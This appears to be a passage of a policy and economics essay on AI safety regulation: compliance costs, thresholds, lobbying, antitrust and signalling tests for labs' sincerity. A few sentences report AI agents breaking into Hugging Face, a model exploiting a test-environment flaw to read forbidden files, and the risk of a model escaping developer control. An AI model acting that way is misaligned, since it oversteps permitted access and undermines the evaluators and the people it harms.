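The refusal may still have been profitable. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cites an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that defence contracts made up perhaps 5 per cent of Anthropic's business. If Anthropic lost all of them, its other revenue would have to grow by just over 5 per cent to replace them. But many new users of a free app never pay, and Anthropic could also lose customers outside defence who sell to the military because of the label.

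OpenAI copied much of Anthropic's position almost at once. It announced a deal with similar limits hours after Anthropic lost its contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By the following Monday it had agreed to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of US citizens, The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026) reports. However, OpenAI couldn't copy Anthropic's record of having given up a contract over those limits.

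The episode is good evidence that a public refusal can attract customers, at least for a few weeks, but weak evidence that safety research can. People could admire the refusal without knowing anything about Anthropic's tests or classifiers, and some were probably reacting to President Trump, who had publicly attacked the company. Zou's survey three months later found Claude still far behind ChatGPT, but there was no matching survey from before the dispute, so we can't tell from it how many of the new users stayed.

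### After the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, customers might have switched to a lab with a better safety record, giving that lab an advantage. Or they might have trusted every lab less, as investors once lowered their valuations of the whole chemical industry after one company's accident.

Frontier labs train their models in similar ways, so one lab's accident is some evidence about the others. A customer would therefore have had some reason to become more wary of Anthropic after OpenAI's accident. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The document giving the new estimate also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't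 meant to reach. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

Policy after the break-in also treated the labs partly as a group. The September accord at the White House covered the leading labs together, and Anthropic's proposed federal law would apply to all large developers. This is only slight evidence of a reputation spillover, because safety rules usually cover a whole industry even when officials know which company caused the problem.

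Share prices are less useful evidence for AI labs than for chemical companies. Alphabet's share price, for instance, depends on search advertising and much else besides Google DeepMind. Repeating Zou's survey, which dates from the month before the break-in, would be a better test. If customers distinguish between labs, Claude's lead over ChatGPT in trust should have grown. Otherwise, trust in both should have fallen, with little change in the ranking. Records of business customers switching suppliers would be better still, because the companies that spend most on AI have more reason than casual users to find out which lab had the accident.

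## Who would bear the cost of AI safety rules

A safety rule that covers every large AI developer can still cost some of them far more than others. The difference depends mainly on how the law separates large developers from small ones and on how much of the required work each lab already does.

### Which developers the rules cover

AI laws usually define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Most also add a financial test to exempt small companies from the most expensive duties. The table compares three laws with the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic's proposal for federal law.

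| Rule | Scope | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same thresholds, for models available in New York | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident; large developers also help to pay for oversight | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
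| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research | A safety framework, regular risk reports and outside evaluation | Fines that rise with revenue; courts could pause new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict existing models |

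SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), targets catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It only partly exempts smaller companies. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when it releases a model. But the report covers basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses, so it should cost little.

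New York's law leaves out most AI start-ups for a different reason. It doesn't apply to companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Of the four rules, the EU's is the least generous to small developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A start-up could pay for that out of one good funding round. The EU rule would cover that start-up and the other three would not, although the EU allows small companies simpler ways to comply.

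The European fines could also be harsher on small companies. The maximum for a lab with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. For a start-up with €20 million, it is €15 million, or 75 per cent. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour. SB 53 therefore can't force a reluctant lab to spend much on safety unless the lab fears bad publicity, and for the same reason it would do little to hurt a rival.

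The thresholds may change. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces.

### What compliance might cost

Few estimates of the cost of AI safety rules have been published. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimates that a high-quality set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000 per model. That is 0.12 per cent of the $191 million that Google reportedly spent on training Gemini, and 0.3 per cent of the $78 million reported for OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson, who worked for an advocacy group that favours mandatory testing, concludes that testing is too cheap to lead to regulatory capture.

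The estimate dates from 2024 and covers only the tests. It leaves out the lawyers, security staff and repeated risk reports that Anthropic's framework would require. Anthropic's staffing suggests how much a serious programme can cost. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that in November 2026 the company was moving more than 100 people from capability work to safety work. If each person costs $500,000 a year, the total is at least $50 million a year, about 200 times Wilson's figure. No current law requires that much, so $50 million is probably a high estimate of what a rule would force a lab to spend.

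The three labs in the next table are invented. The leading lab spends $1 billion on training its main model, which is what Wilson expected by 2027. The challenger spends as much as Google did on Gemini, and the start-up spends the $14 million calculated above. Each releases one model a year and does no safety work beforehand.

| | Annual revenue | $235,000 of tests, share of training cost | $235,000 of tests, share of revenue | $50 million programme, share of revenue |
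|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $20 billion | 0.02% | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| Well-funded challenger | $600 million | 0.12% | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 1.7% | 1.2% | 250% |

The start-up could never afford the full programme, but the American rules don't require it to. The effect on the challenger depends on how much the rules cost it. At 0.04 per cent of revenue, they won't protect anyone's market position, but at 8.3 per cent they could easily push the challenger into a loss. The true figure is somewhere in between, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

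Delay could cost the challenger more than the programme itself does. Suppose its new model would bring in $30 million a month, but the release has to wait two months because the few qualified evaluators are busy. The company would lose $60 million in sales. A leading lab would lose more money from the same delay, but it would still have income from other products.

### Thresholds that catch serious challengers

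Provos argues that exempting small companies doesn't answer the charge that safety rules keep out competitors. A start-up can experiment freely while it is below the threshold, but the rules apply once it becomes a credible threat to the established labs. Those labs lose nothing from the exemption, because the exempt companies would not have taken many of their customers anyway.

A threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a lab with a 20 per cent profit margin grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue. If crossing the threshold costs it $50 million a year, its profit falls from $98 million to $52 million, and it needs $740 million in revenue to earn $98 million again. If crossing the threshold costs $235,000, the effect on its profit is negligible.

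Provos correctly adds that the $1 billion spending test can apply to a lab with no revenue, but such a lab could pay for even the $50 million programme with 5 per cent of its research budget. The more serious worry for such a lab is that a court or an evaluator could delay its first product.

The other half of the argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $4.40 per million output tokens for its open-weight model GLM 5.2. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Anthropic's proposed financial thresholds may exempt Z.ai for now. But Anthropic also proposes to replace the computing threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper, and Provos expects this to bring cheap open-weight models under the rules. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, a rule that delayed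 or excluded those models would protect Anthropic's high prices.

David Sacks made the opposite complaint in October. He asked whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier and said that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to a fixed computing threshold, since $14 million training runs will soon be common. The obvious remedy is to define the frontier by capability, but Provos objects to that change. Anthropic's financial tests would also exempt most of Silicon Valley if the bill includes them and Congress raises their thresholds as the industry grows.

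If a cheap open-weight model can help someone make a biological weapon, exempting it because of its maker's size would defeat the purpose of the rule. Provos replies that covering such models wouldn't work anyway, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. An American law would bind law-abiding Americans while everyone else kept using the model. The law might also hurt defenders. After the Hugging Face break-in, commercial models refused to help the company analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, so it used GLM 5.2 instead.

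This reply is much stronger for hacking than for biology. Provos reproduced the kind of security findings that Anthropic had used to justify tighter controls, partly with open-weight models, which is good evidence that those abilities have already spread. On biology, the main evidence is a trial of mid-2025 models, in which novices with AI help did no better in the laboratory than those without it. Provos accepts that newer models may do better. A rule that delays a dangerous capability by a year could also be worth having even if the capability later spreads.

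### A draft bill that critics called too weak

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

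Many AI safety advocates were angry about the draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim also called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, and thought that passing the draft could prevent stronger regulation later.

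These criticisms don't fit well with the idea of a moat. A lab that wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to make it hard for the government to block their models. A narrow blocking power protects all the large labs, including Anthropic's most direct competitors. If the draft served Anthropic's business interests, it did so mainly by keeping regulation light. That is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges, though it would still count as capture under the wider definition that Wei and colleagues use.

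The draft's rules on evaluators also look weak. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and warn it within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger, but labs could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this safeguard isn't enough while labs choose their own evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would also help small labs that can't compete for the best ones.

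Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft can anchor the negotiations. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

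### Which labs would a 60-to-90-day wait hurt?

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November goes further than the October draft. Labs would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. The government could also block training. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and following the federal law wouldn't protect a lab from being sued. Large companies would value a shield against lawsuits, so its absence is slight evidence against regulatory capture.

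The newest idea is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A lab that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Parekh says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Which labs lose most depends on whether the waiting period covers models that only match an existing one, which Amodei's outline leaves open. Suppose lab A finishes a new model on 1 January 2027 and lab B finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If both must wait 75 days, A can start using its model on 17 March and B on 15 June, so A keeps its 90-day lead. If the wait applies only to models that are better than any existing one, B can start on 1 April, which cuts A's lead to 15 days.

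Amodei refers to models with "significantly greater capabilities" without saying what they must be greater than. Anthropic's voluntary version of the rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which suggests that he means greater than those of the most capable existing models. If so, the rule would burden the leading lab most. Anthropic has recently led on several tests, so it may be asking for a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors.

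Among labs that have to wait, the one that relies most on AI to do its research would lose the most. A lab would lose less if it makes progress mainly by buying more chips, or if its new model is only slightly better than the old one it can keep using. A challenger below the frontier wouldn't have to wait. Unless the law also restricted customers, it might even rent the leader's new model for its own research while the leader's researchers were still waiting to use it.

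Chinese labs would gain in the same way. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If America alone imposed a 75-day wait on each generation of models, researchers there could carry on with older models in the meantime, so American labs would lose less than 75 days each time. If they did lose the full 75 days, a nine-month lead would disappear after four generations. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months in total. Lifland, whose organisation wants a much longer slowdown, stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

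Unlike a testing requirement, which burdens small labs most, a mandatory delay most hurts the lab with the best model. That makes a delay the hardest of the rules discussed here to explain as an attempt to keep out challengers.

Anthropic itself has also started following a weaker version of the rule. It will wait 14 days before using a frontier model for capability research, and it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a long time commercially if labs are only a few months apart. But Lifland calculates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers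 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them.

Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, which fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But this is very weak evidence, because investors learned several things at once and the price change covers only a few hours and isn't adjusted for the rest of the market. Investors may also have thought that Congress would ignore the proposal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside the company.

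### What the labs have lobbied for

If safety laws protected large labs from competition, most large labs should want them. Their record suggests that most don't.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and a shutdown mechanism for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models of that size, supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

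Anthropic supported SB 53, the milder bill that followed. The California Assembly's analysis lists no other frontier lab as a supporter. It lists two trade groups as opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three more that would oppose the bill unless it was amended. One of these was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. A lab can resist a bill through an association without opposing it under its own name, so its public statements may make it look friendlier to regulation than it is.

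OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 either. It asked the governor to count labs as complying with California's rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones. This would have reduced duplicated paperwork, but a lab without a European business would have gained less from it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

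The labs and people close to them have also spent money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict state AI laws. The fund targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

The RAISE Act is the clearest example of what the industry's lobbying achieved. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that the governor sought to scale the bill back after tech companies lobbied against it. The resulting amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier draft also required third-party audits,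 but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The same amendment defined a large developer by its revenue instead of the computing power it uses. A lab that has trained huge models but sold little can now avoid the extra duties. This round of lobbying therefore weakened the law and helped well-funded challengers rather than protecting established labs from competition, though companies were still shaping a safety law to suit themselves.

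Anthropic is the exception. It may support safety laws because it believes in them or because it has already paid for much of what they require. The second explanation is weakened somewhat by the fact that OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047, even though they had also built safety teams and published frameworks by the time it reached the governor. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the bill might also have exposed them to costly lawsuits, but having safety teams and frameworks is evidently not enough to make a lab ask for a law.

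Large labs also influence policy by employing the people who understand it. Since working on the guide *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of bias in the guide, since few people know the subject well and the labs hire many of them, but they leave future challengers with fewer experts to speak for them. The R Street Institute points out that established companies have already paid to organise themselves politically, whereas entrepreneurs who haven't yet entered the market are poorly represented.

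### When labs agree among themselves

Instead of waiting for Congress, labs could agree with one another to slow down. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. If three labs all delayed their new models by six months, the effect would be the same as a cartel's, because customers would have to keep using the old models and no lab would need to cut its prices to keep up.

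Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains how American courts would judge safety agreements between AI labs. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause triggered by dangerous test results could easily look like a restriction of output. OpenAI has publicly promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to human-level AI and to start helping it, but even keeping that promise might break the law.

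Sharing test methods or warnings about incidents is much less risky, because it needn't reduce what anyone sells, but uncertainty may still discourage labs from doing it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason, but the labs may equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor.

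Some forms of cooperation would help smaller labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that labs could share computing power for safety tests, which would reduce the fixed cost that the moat argument depends on. But a group of leading labs could set a standard that suited its members and then press customers to buy only from labs that met it. An antitrust exemption should therefore depend on whether outsiders can join and use the results on fair terms.

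Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. An existing law on joint research has courts judge cooperating firms under the rule of reason and limits the damages those firms might have to pay, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they were temporary, transparent and open to review. Those conditions would also make it harder to disguise a cartel as a safety measure. It would be quicker for the government to replace its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which it withdrew in December 2024, or for a lab to ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan.

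American antitrust law is far more lenient towards firms that ask the government for a restriction than towards firms that agree on one privately. In the Pennington case, which concerned coal producers and miners' wages, the Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials don't violate antitrust law, even if the firms intend to eliminate competition. Labs can therefore lobby together for a compulsory 60-day wait without breaking the law, though they might break it by agreeing privately to the same wait. This gives a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down a good legal reason to ask for regulation, but it also protects a lab that wants to use regulation against its rivals.

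## Signalling theory and tests for a sincere safety commitment

A lab that asks for regulation may want everyone to be careful, or it may want to raise its rivals' costs. Its executives would tell a Senate committee much the same thing in either case. Outsiders can learn more by asking which of the lab's actions would not have been worthwhile for a lab that didn't care about safety.

### Spence's model

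Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, applied this reasoning to employers who can't tell good applicants from bad ones. In his example, weak applicants are worth 1 to an employer and strong ones are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a weak applicant 1 and a strong applicant only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so he gets no education. A strong applicant has to spend only 0.75 to earn 1 more, so he gets 1.5 units. Employers then find that educated applicants are worth more, so they keep paying them more.

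Let B be what a lab gains if outsiders believe it is careful about safety. An act separates careful labs from careless ones if a careful lab would lose less than B by doing it and a careless lab would lose more.

An expensive act can show that a lab is careful only if it would cost a careless lab more. Suppose B, the benefit of being thought careful, is $100 million, and a lab considers letting outside inspectors search its systems without notice and publish what they find. This would cost a careful lab $20 million in staff time and minor embarrassment. A careless lab would lose another $200 million in repairs and cancelled contracts, so only the careful lab would let the inspectors in. A $60 million donation to a university safety centre, however, would cost both labs the same. If it were enough to convince people, both labs would donate, so people couldn't use the donation to tell which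 lab was careful.

Economists call it pooling when every lab does the same thing whatever its type. In another version of Spence's example, employers assume that anyone without a certain level of education is weak, so everybody gets that education and employers learn nothing from it. Published safety frameworks could persist for the same reason. If the lack of one alarms people, every lab has a reason to publish one, even if it intends to ignore it. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that pooling can survive even when signalling costs would allow the types to separate. AI may make pooling more common, because AI assistance can make imitation easier, as *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) shows.

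Spence also points out that if education is productive enough, everyone invests in it and it may stop being a signal. Similarly, every sensible lab adopts a safety measure that pays for itself, so adopting it is not evidence of sincerity, although the measure may prevent a lot of harm.

A lab may also have no way to signal its commitment that is both convincing and worth the cost. Spence gives a case in which people can buy only one unit of education or three. One unit is too cheap to distinguish anybody, and three cost more than they are worth even to strong applicants. A lab might likewise find that a press release is so easy to issue that it convinces nobody, while a year without training new models costs far more than B.

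A signal can be hard to fake without being expensive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) gives the example of gazelles, which jump high when they see a predator and so show that they would be hard to catch. A good result on a surprise test could similarly be a hard-to-fake signal of a lab's commitment to safety.

### How much a promise should change your mind

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is careful. It then makes a promise that 90 per cent of careful labs and 80 per cent of careless labs would make. Among 100 careful and 100 careless labs, 90 of the careful ones and 80 of the careless ones would make the promise. The probability that this lab is careful is therefore 90 out of 170, or about 53 per cent.

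If the lab does something that 60 per cent of careful labs and 10 per cent of careless labs would do, the probability that it is careful rises to 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent. Fewer careful labs would do this than make the promise, but it is much better evidence because so few careless labs would do it.

| What the lab does | Careful labs that would do it | Careless labs that would do it | Probability it is careful, from 50% | Probability it is careful, from 20% |
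|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the promise | 90% | 80% | 53% | 22% |
| Doesn't make the promise | 10% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Takes the costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Doesn't take the costly act | 40% | 90% | 31% | 10% |

A lab reveals more by refusing to make the promise than by making it. This is typical of pooling, in which sincere and insincere labs make the same promise, so only a lab that refuses stands out.

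About fifteen such promises would be as convincing as the one act, but only if they were independent. In practice they wouldn't be, because a careless lab that makes one easy promise will probably make the next one too.

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. When people disagree about a lab, they often accept the same account of what it did but differ on how likely a careless lab would have been to do the same.

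### Showing regulators that safety is affordable

A company may also act voluntarily to influence what officials believe a rule would cost. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) models two firms that can use either a dirty technology or a clean one. The firms know how much the clean technology costs, but the government doesn't. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is cheap, and initially thinks it is probably too expensive. One firm can use the clean technology more cheaply than the other.

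A firm that can adopt a clean technology at a lower cost than its rival may do so before any law requires it, even though this lowers its profit for a while. The government concludes that the technology is affordable and makes it compulsory. The rival's costs then rise by more than the first firm's, and the first firm earns back the profit it lost.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, if the technology is cheap, the rule raises the first firm's profit by 56 per cent and cuts its rival's by 75 per cent. The rule still raises the first firm's profit by 27 per cent if the technology is expensive, so the firm would like the government to believe the technology is cheap. But to bluff, the firm has to spend a period using the expensive technology alone, with profit 44 per cent lower. Bluffing is worthwhile only if the firm gives the period after the rule at least 1.65 times as much weight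 as the period before it. When firms are that patient, the government can't fully trust the signal, and it sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

Another example is closer to AI safety testing. A newcomer must pay a fixed cost to enter the market, and can't earn it back if the government requires the clean technology. The established firm adopts the technology early so that the government will require it and the newcomer will stay out.

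Denicolò thinks the model may explain the behaviour of Arco, an oil company that developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s. Arco asked California to consider basing its new standards on this gasoline, and supported the rules that the state adopted in 1992. The refiners' association strongly opposed them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco gained at its competitors' expense.

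In this model, a firm's early action shows what clean production costs, but not whether the firm cares about pollution. If only firms with cheap technology gain from acting early, the government regulates exactly when it should, even though the firm acts only to hurt its rival.

This strategy differs from pre-emption, in which a firm acts early to prevent a law, because the firm in Denicolò's model lobbies for the law. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore hard to explain as pre-emption, but it fits both Denicolò's model and a sincere concern for safety.

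Denicolò accepts that the conditions for this kind of signalling are restrictive. The government in the model wants only to maximise social welfare and knows how much more the rule would cost the rival. Real officials who watch a leading lab test its models learn what testing costs that lab, but they may learn very little about what it would cost a newcomer.

### Costly signals in AI

In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report describes four types of cost that can make a promise believable.

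| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, often repeatedly | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

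*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) is the source of the four types and tested them in experiments. All four could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The experiments were designed for international relations, so they are only suggestive about companies. There is good reason to expect reducible costs to work for labs, though, because a lab that really uses its interpretability tools gets more of its money back than one that bought them for show. Spence's model requires this kind of difference in cost.

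Two of the report's three case studies concern governments, one on military AI and the other on AI that respects democratic values. The third compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their models. OpenAI published a system card about GPT-4's risks when it launched the model. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the report treats the lost revenue as an instalment cost. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report says the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to the article, the report led to a confrontation with Altman, who then allegedly tried to have her removed.

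Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot was better evidence of a sincere safety commitment than the system card, because a careless lab would lose less by publishing a document than by giving up months of sales. But a careless lab might also have waited if it lacked computing power or expected its chatbot to sell badly. The strength of the evidence depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait, which outsiders can't easily find out. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see costs differently from governments.

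### Sincerity doesn't guarantee safety

A lab's sincerity about safety is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing risk. If a lab encrypts its model weights only to stop competitors from stealing them, it also makes them harder for terrorists to steal. Delaying a model out of real concern, on the other hand, may achieve nothing if a rival releases a similar one the next week.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects purely altruistic self-regulation to be rare, because shareholders tend to replace managers who give up profit for the public good, or competitors drive the company out of business. Lenox allows an exception when a few private owners are willing to accept lower returns. If this is right, a lab's promises may become less reliable after it sells shares to the public.

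A lab's sincerity matters mainly when outsiders can't measure its effect on risk, because a sincere lab is more likely to do the right thing when nobody is checking. Catastrophic AI risk is hard to measure, so motives matter more for AI than they did for toxic emissions.

Motives can also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard signalling models assume an actor's type is fixed, whereas governments change their staff and aims. Companies do too, so a promise that would still bind a less scrupulous successor is worth more than good evidence about the current chief executive's motives.

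### Six tests

These six tests draw on signalling theory and the record of older programmes. A strategic lab, meaning one that does safety work only for commercial gain, could pass any one of them but would find it much harder to pass all six for many years.

1. **Did outcomes improve more than in a comparison group?** This tests risk reduction and not sincerity. Responsible Care failed it on emissions. There are too few frontier labs for a good control group, but a lab could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its users and count the harmful answers in each half. A strategic lab could pass by choosing an outcome that is easy to improve, or by publishing only the trials that went well. The test is more convincing if the lab names the outcome in advance.

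2. **Does someone the lab doesn't control check its work?** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors have no direct financial stake in the labs they assess. It also recommends that they disclose other ties and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a lab. This is a demanding standard, because many experts own shares in the labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the labs grades that they don't control, though it also uses a company survey. A strategic lab could accept a fully independent auditor and then limit what the auditor examines, much as Responsible Care's audits covered management systems but not emission levels.

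3. **Does the lab pay more if it breaks its promise?** Suppose a lab deposits $200 million and loses it if it breaks a promise. A careful lab with a 5 per cent chance of breaking the promise expects to lose $10 million. A careless lab with an 80 per cent chance expects to lose $160 million. If B is $100 million, only the careful lab makes the deposit. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the expected losses for one violation are $50,000 and $800,000, so both labs would make the promise. A strategic lab could pass by wording the promise so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach, or by changing it just before breaking it. It could also decline to promise anything. In the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers that break a safety commitment can be punished, but those that never made one can't.

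4. **Does the lab keep its promise when that becomes expensive?** The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that voluntary commitments to transparency are unstable because business incentives change. More capable models may earn more, so a delay costs more, as CDT (2025) points out. A strategic lab could keep its promises while they are cheap and break them once enough is at stake. Patell and Guest describe the same problem with an aggressive state, which could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage. A lab that gave up $50 million to keep its word has therefore shown little about what it would do for $5 billion. It could also stage a sacrifice by announcing a safety delay for a model that wasn't ready.

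5. **Does the lab share its safety methods with rivals?** A lab that wanted a moat would keep its best methods to itself. But a strategic lab could share methods that only large labs can afford to use, or try to make its own method the industry standard. It might even share something valuable out of self-interest, because a rival's accident could damage its own reputation. Failing this test isn't conclusive either, since some safeguards work better if attackers don't know the details.

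6. **Does the lab support rules that bind it too?** This is the easiest test for a strategic lab to pass, because a rule can bind a lab and still hurt its rivals more, as it does in Denicolò's model. The lab could also endorse a bill that it expects to fail, or leave its trade association to oppose the bill. Its support is better evidence if the rule would cost it more than its competitors, as a waiting period for the most capable model might.

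## What AI labs promised and what they did

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and assigned nobody to check compliance.

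### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

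The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Results on individual questions varied even more.

| What the company published evidence of | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what its models can do | 16 |
| Reporting what people shouldn't use its models for | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
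| Testing for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
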